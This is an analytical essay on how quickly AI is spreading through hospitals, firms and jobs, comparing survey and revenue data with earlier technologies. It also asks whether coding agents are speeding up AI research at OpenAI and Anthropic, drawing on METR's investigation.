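Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Their own essay includes a counterexample, Epic's first sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals used despite its poor accuracy. It came with software they already had, and hospitals often adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. By 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their medical records, and generative AI is now even more common, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

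An older example is software that marks possible tumours on mammograms, which the FDA approved in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who compared 43 clinics found that the seven that had adopted such software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

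In all these medical cases, a professional made the final decision, which made adoption easier. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that such tools only advise, and that their prediction holds for systems that act alone. The radiology market supports their view, since it has hundreds of assistive tools but very few autonomous ones. Waymo is the main exception. Its cars have no driver, and its rides increased tenfold in under two years, although that growth followed many years of development.

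A professional's signature is also an imperfect safeguard. In a 2004 study that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who saw the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while a second group that read the same images without prompts found 68%. The difference was greatest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Fast adoption can therefore bring harm without much benefit, and the number of hospitals using AI does not show whether it is helping or harming patients.

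## How fast AI is spreading, compared with earlier technologies

Adoption figures for the whole economy are as hard to interpret as those for hospitals. Recent estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from 18% to 78%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### What the surveys count

The lowest estimates come from the Census Bureau, which regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that some firms answered no even though they used AI for hiring, accounting or research. The bureau therefore changed the question to cover any business function, which almost doubled reported use, according to TechInformed.

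The change also makes growth hard to measure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption under the old question rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. By the end of December it was 18% under the new question, but most of that increase came from the change in wording. From then until May 2026 it stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

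These figures count a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census data by employment, which raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%.

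The 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, according to a November 2025 survey of senior executives. Weighting the Census figures by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys, so most of the gap must have causes other than firm size, though Allen thinks firm size explains a considerable part of it. Allen suggests that executives may know more about their firm's AI use than the people who answer the Census Bureau's survey, or may feel pressure to report some use.

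### From trying AI to saving time

Surveys of individuals give a better idea of how much people use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults every quarter since August 2024. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in the first survey, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, up from 33%.

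The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives narrower measures from the same survey. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. AI assisted with 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. If all of that saving went to weekly users, they saved an average of a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Workers estimated these savings themselves and may be wrong, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

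In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have reached 50% use among the people who perform them. Adoption is 87% among computer scientists and 10% among licensed practical and vocational nurses. Among medical secretaries it is 17%, compared with the 61% researchers had predicted from the nature of their tasks. The St. Louis Fed links low use in such jobs to sensitive records.

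People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, by the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026), fits this pattern. It describes adoption as a slow social process in which most people wait until others have shown them that a tool is useful. But the keenest people may also have started first, and they might have used AI heavily anyway.

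In late 2025 several measures of AI use seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. It also estimates that the employment-weighted Census figure had slipped to 11% under the old question. But Allen reports that use at work in the quarterly survey grew faster in the three months to November than in any earlier quarter. Weekly use then rose another four points by mid-2026, so a few weak months are poor evidence of a lasting plateau.

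### From saved time to profit

People report gains from AI in their own work more often than in their organisation's earnings. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among those who used AI in their work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents said it had increased their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier.

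About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reorganisation. However, the group has only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money.

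*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found even smaller effects. It surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%.

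The two surveys cover different countries and dates, so we cannot compare 0.29% directly with the 2.2% of hours that American workers say they save. Still, saved time might not lead to more sales. Workers may overestimate it, spend it on work that customers do not pay for, or pass more work to a colleague who has no time to check it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write.

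Executives would also struggle to notice a small gain. If a firm's sales vary by 5% from year to year, a 2% improvement could easily go unnoticed. Their answers are good evidence that AI had not transformed most firms by the start of 2026, but they only weakly suggest that it had no effect.

| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | St. Louis Fed |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | St. Louis Fed |
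| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 17–20% | Census Bureau |
| Organisations where AI has added to earnings | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Working hours in which AI assists | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Working hours saved | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

The 37% is higher than the share of firms using AI at all because nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly, and respondents come disproportionately from large ones.

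### How much of the use is coding

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude's work by the occupation it normally belongs to. In the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of use, while 4% of American workers are in those occupations.

Use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, has become more varied. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*. Anthropic attributes part of this change to programmers who moved to Claude Code, which reaches the model through a separate developer interface. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the developer interface, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is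 widening*. More varied use of Claude.ai is therefore weak evidence that AI use as a whole is moving away from code.

These figures describe one company's customers, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. The classification has problems too. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who classify chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that many occupations share. Managers also use AI for work outside their own field. They make up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions.

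Spending is even more concentrated than use. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, found that 1% of its customers account for 80% of business spending on AI tokens, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). AI companies can therefore grow very quickly by selling more to a few heavy users, while most firms change little. Many of those heavy users are probably software companies, so fast revenue growth is mainly evidence about software, where AI is already strongest.

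### Users and revenue

*Are AI's Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, a little over three years after its release. The number has grown since, but OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. One analytics company found that daily use of chatbots fell in four of the five months to April. Deccan Herald reported that in February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the spread of AI "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible.

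Revenue has grown faster than any of the adoption measures. In late November 2025, Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year. In May 2026, Kantrowitz wrote that Anthropic alone was on course for more than $30 billion in revenue that year, and press reports over the summer put its annual rate far higher. Mint also cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI companies will need about $650 billion a year in revenue to justify what technology firms plan to spend on infrastructure by 2030.

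AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. A customer that spends $10 million in one month adds $120 million to the run rate, even if it buys nothing the next month. *The State of AI, 2026* (Alberto, 2026) gives reasons to expect some of this revenue to disappear. Many large customers are trying AI agents seriously for the first time, and other AI start-ups account for much of the spending. Uber's staff used up its 2026 AI budget by April, and the company then capped monthly spending.

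Robin Hanson claimed in November 2026 that AI revenue had plateaued. The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark that month by Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman. He said that customers had until recently increased their use of AI by more than enough to make up for lower prices, but that over the previous two months the increase had been too small to do so. If the price of AI falls by 10%, customers have to use about 11% more for spending to stay the same, so spending can fall even while use grows.

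Two months of Ramp's data are too few to establish a plateau, but they are a reason to watch revenue closely. The data cover only spending by Ramp's business customers, which leaves out consumers and most foreign firms. Glyman said the change might not last. He also suggested that cheaper models had become good enough for much office work, such as accounting. If so, AI companies could earn less while AI spread faster, because firms could do the same work for less money.

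### Factory electrification

AI's spread is most often compared with that of electricity in factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how long electricity's benefits took to arrive. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another two decades for that share to reach half. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

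Part of the delay came from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to the shaft. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. The bigger benefits came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the change also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers, which firms had to find by experiment.

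An AI chatbot that drafts emails in an otherwise unchanged office is like the single large motor. The comparison would fit less well if AI agents could help redesign the office, because electric motors could not help redesign factories.

### Electricity, computers and the internet on matched measures

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, measuring each from the year it first reached a mass market.

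| Technology | Starting point | Share of American adults using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% after three years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% after two years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, late 2022 | At least 40% within two years, 62% after three and a half |

By this measure, generative AI has spread about twice as fast as the other two, but its lead comes mainly from use outside work. Bick and colleagues found that it had spread within workplaces about as fast as the personal computer.

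The comparison favours AI in two ways. An early personal computer cost thousands of dollars, whereas anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. People who bought a computer also probably used it for more hours than someone who asks a chatbot a question once a month. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that in August 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They concluded that AI might have spread much more slowly than the computer.

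The comparison with electricity gives a different result when it measures intensity of use. David's figures are shares of factory power, so the closest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it. Less than four years after ChatGPT, this was 6.3%, more than electricity's share of factory power after 17 years. But AI could use existing computers and networks, while electricity companies had to build power stations and lines. Using AI during an hour of work is also a much smaller change than running a machine entirely on electricity.

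The same measure gives a rough idea of how long wider use might take. The share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about seven quarters. Adoption of new technologies often follows an S-curve, in which the ratio of use to non-use, p/(1 − p), grows at a constant rate. This ratio rose from 0.043 to 0.067. At that rate, it would reach 1, meaning half of all hours are assisted, in about ten years. If the share instead rose by a constant number of percentage points each year, reaching half would take about 35 years.

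On the S-curve, AI would go from about 5% to 50% in roughly half the time that factory electricity took. That is fast by historical standards but much slower than Amodei's forecast for white-collar jobs seems to require. Seven quarters of data are too few to tell which curve AI will follow, and a better model could change the rate.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a reason official statistics might miss the early benefits of a technology like AI. Firms have to invest in training, data and new procedures before they gain much, and national accounts leave out most of this investment because it produces nothing that anyone sells.

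Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, for a total of $10 million. It moves five of them to reorganising its records and procedures for AI. Measured output falls to $9.5 million, so productivity appears to fall by 5%, although the five have made something of lasting value. Later the five return to their ordinary work, and the new procedures let the 100 employees produce 8% more than at the start, or $10.8 million. Measured productivity is then almost 14% above its low point. A graph of these figures dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

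But a useless technology would produce the same dip. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence that firms are making the hidden investment. McKinsey's survey provides little such evidence, since only a quarter of respondents outside the most successful group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their work. In the other firms, flat profits probably mean that the reorganisation has not begun, although some may be investing in data and training first.

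National productivity figures cannot yet settle the question either. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of working hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later. If firms had turned every saved hour into equally valuable output, this would have added about 0.55 points to productivity growth over the year. That is around eight times Acemoglu's annual estimate, but productivity growth often varies by more than 0.55 points from year to year for other reasons. The real contribution was probably smaller, since few executives noticed any effect.

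According to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*, Anthropic estimated from Claude's use that AI could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity over a decade. It then reduced this to between 1% and 1.2% to allow for failed tasks and the work of checking and correcting. Even the lower range depends on firms adopting AI widely, which the surveys suggest will take time.

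### Young workers

AI might affect hiring before it affects total employment, because a firm can leave a job unfilled more easily than it can dismiss someone. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay off a worker. This would most affect people looking for their first job.

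The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In a later update, the gap had widened.

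The study accounts for changes that affect a whole firm, so a general fall in a company's sales cannot explain the result. Causes that affected exposed occupations in particular are harder to rule out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Both could have reduced junior programming jobs without AI. A relative decline also does not show how many jobs have disappeared. If the number of young programmers stayed at 100 while the number of young nurses rose from 100 to 115, programmers would be 13% behind even though no programming jobs had disappeared.

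Anthropic's hiring points in the same direction. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before, and that managers now look more for autonomy and judgement. By August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. This makes a link between AI and the change in hiring plausible, but one fast-growing AI company is not typical, and it could be hiring more junior staff in total even as their share falls.

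Employers' predictions are a poor guide to how AI will affect employment. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had contributed to a reduction. Now 39% expect one. Researchers could learn more by comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for software, and tracking how many people of each age they hired. If each firm's junior hiring fell soon after it adopted AI, whatever the year, interest rates and the pandemic would be much weaker explanations for the decline.

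## Whether AI that is good at code speeds up AI research

AI companies are well placed to benefit from AI that is good at code. Their researchers work mostly on computers and can use a new model months before anyone else. If coding agents speed up AI research enough, even gains concentrated in code could lead to progress in many other areas.

### How the feedback works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if its training text contained fewer repeated passages. She spends five days writing code to remove the repeats and train two small models, waits three days for the training to finish, and takes two days to interpret the results. If a coding agent cuts the programming to one day, she finishes in six days instead of ten and can start on her next idea. The ideas that work go into her company's next model, which works better as an agent.

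Even if programming took no time, training and interpretation would still take five days, so her work could at most double in speed unless AI helped with those too. She could have agents test ten ideas at once, but the training would then need ten times as many chips. She also has to decide which ideas to use the chips on, and to check whether a better score comes from a better model or from a mistake in the test.

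OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described the same limits. Improving a model requires success in new ideas, tests, infrastructure and debugging, and a failure in any of them can delay the rest. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal, so the record was not due to agents alone. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

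### What OpenAI's agents do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published under the same title on 18 November, estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The 46% and 35% figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table shows how much success depended on the kind of task.

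| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The lowest figure is for programming, which is AI's strongest field on most benchmarks. Agents can be good at some kinds of code and still usually get others wrong, including some that an AI company needs. The figure doesn't show that agents are worse at code than at answering questions, because the tasks probably differ in length and difficulty.

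OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 10% of programming tasks. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of requests and programming made up the rest, overall success would rise from 22% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also make the improvement look smaller than it was, because OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were handing over more long and high-level tasks. Testing the March and October models on the same set of old requests would remove the problem.

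People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. According to Infobae (2026), the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These are recollections from a few employees, but they are the most direct evidence on who comes up with research ideas, the step where people are supposed to be hardest to replace.

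Researchers nevertheless use the agents heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at OpenAI's list prices. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure effort, which could include hours spent on bad ideas.

A survey of 101 research staff gives a better idea of what the work is worth. They were asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to team size, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If output grows only with the square root of team size, because people duplicate each other's work, the multiplier is about 1.3. The staff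 were answering hypothetical questions, and programmers have misjudged the benefits of AI before.

### Minutes or hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks such data contradict the forecasts of rapid self-improvement. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasters have used Epoch's capabilities index to estimate 80% time horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times Naam's figures. Their rule of thumb is that five more points on the index double the time horizon. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

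Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools the agents use. Such failures have a large effect when the threshold is high. If 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8/0.85). He says the uncertainty about these adjustments does not change his conclusions much.

Two other differences are harder to correct for. METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular field might finish up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. OpenAI's lengths are estimates of how long its requests would take a person, which might be closer to an expert's time. Extrapolating from the index can also overshoot. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used it in the spring to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours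 for Claude Mythos, roughly twice METR's later estimate. Correcting for both differences, by factors of ten and two, would shrink Naam's gap for OpenAI from a factor of 33 to less than two. Ten is the top of the range, though, so some of the gap is probably real.

Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing, depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's figures for the two lengths of task are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. Treating the ranges as single tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's kind of curve gives these horizons:

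| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, not far below the 3.4-fold growth that a doubling every four months would produce. The 80% horizon barely moved. Estimating it requires extrapolating from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes, so its match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But its slow growth fits his finding that reliability has improved much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

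How much this slows research depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Say a task takes a researcher three hours, and she needs 15 minutes to explain it to an agent and 15 minutes to check the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and she does the task herself when it fails, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes an hour, the saving falls to 4%. An agent that fails about half the time can therefore be valuable for watching a training run, where mistakes are easy to see, but save almost no time on subtle code.

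Agents can also work with human help. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A time horizon for unaided work does not measure the benefit of that help, so Naam's figures are good evidence that AI will not replace researchers soon, but weaker evidence that it will not speed them up.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

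The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Infobae reports that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled comes from this figure.

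The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also thinks progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

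The result also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot test those models, and because of Anthropic's redactions, they must take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster.

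METR's independence gives its judgment some weight. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also disagreed with Anthropic, which had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might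 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

#### How much of it AI caused

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train each model. But many other causes are possible, and METR thinks some of them mattered more than AI in late 2025.

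Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

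The amount of code is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, each researcher got more than twice as much done. For example, if coding was 40% of the work and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1, eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or 2.3 times the output. If the two are complements, the implied gain is larger, because researchers would have little reason to write so much code unless they were also getting more of their other work done.

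Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His assumption about the value of a line of code is doubtful, because programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study also changed about eight times as many lines with supervised agents but published only slightly more releases.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The index put that share at 26% in August 2026. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran without people. In its September post on the index, Anthropic reported that the share had been under 1% in February and that its own models had made the ratings. Relying on those ratings is a serious weakness in a measure of what the models can do.

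Even at face value, the index's 26% would account for at most about half of the acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's figures imply that AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. If both figures are roughly right, much of the benefit must come from help with work that people still lead, which is what METR's interviewees described.

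#### Spending as a rival explanation

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. This need not conflict with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and small experiments. If such spending accounted for half of the extra speed, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.45 instead of 1.7.

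Spending and AI are hard to separate, however, because a company that runs thousands of dollars' worth of agents per researcher per day is both spending more and using more AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because growth in spending has to slow when investors stop increasing it, while better agents might give a larger speed-up for the same money. A breakdown of Anthropic's costs into staff, agents, experiments and data would help separate the two.

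Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Followers can copy approaches that others have shown to work, so they may improve quickly for a while without help from AI. The estimate is lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included, which is consistent with this.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely on agents. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is only 1.17 times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the indices differ and an average over more than a year would dilute an acceleration that began in mid-2026. Still, if agents alone could double the pace of research, it would be surprising to see so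 little acceleration at OpenAI for much longer.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

A twofold speed-up in AI research can be important even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. If research stayed twice as fast for the next decade, it would produce as much progress as 20 years at the old rate. For progress to keep accelerating without ever more people and chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

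A simple model makes this exact. Let A be how productive AI is at research. Two numbers then matter:

- r is the number of times A doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It falls as new ideas become harder to find.
- θ is the percentage by which research speeds up when A rises by 1%, with the number of people and chips fixed.

If A grows as the r-th power of total research, and the speed of research grows as the θ-th power of A, each doubling of A takes

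2^(1/r − θ)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates by itself only if r × θ is greater than 1.

| r | θ | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

If the first doubling took a year, the next three would take about eight and a half, six and four months in the top row. In the bottom row, the second would take 17 months and the third two years. AI would still speed up research in that case, but progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips, as they have done so far.

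Outsiders don't know r or θ well. Past growth gives some idea of r. For example, if total research had doubled every year while A doubled one and a half times a year, r would be 1.5. But people, chips and AI have all improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. θ is probably well below 1 while people choose the direction of research and do much of the checking, and it should rise as AI takes over more steps.

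A limited supply of chips could then reduce it again. Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally in research, and the number of chips is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the speed of research. At 0.7 the limit is about fivefold, and above 1 there is no limit. Better algorithms would raise the limit by letting the same chips run more experiments. When new security rules restricted work on Astra in August, OpenAI's researchers quickly redirected chips. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Such quick reuse shows that the chips were valuable, which fits with computing power being scarce.

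METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. The estimate of the speed-up rose from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 when METR added newer unreleased models. Self-sustaining feedback would produce an increasing speed-up, but METR's confidence interval easily includes 1.7, so the rise could be noise.

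Forecasters used to expect less acceleration. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration even if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. They were forecasting growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, so Anthropic's speed-up of 1.9 does not refute their forecasts. But if METR is right, the agents behind that speed-up still rely on people for month-long projects. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety rules.

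AI could also speed up AI research a lot while its gains stay narrow, because researchers keep the changes that raise their scores, and those scores come mostly from easily checked tasks. Better models for law or nursing would also need realistic practice tasks, and building environments for training and testing is one of the jobs OpenAI's agents do worst, with a 29% success rate. If that rate rose quickly, it would do more than another gain in monitoring to spread AI's progress in code to the rest of the economy.
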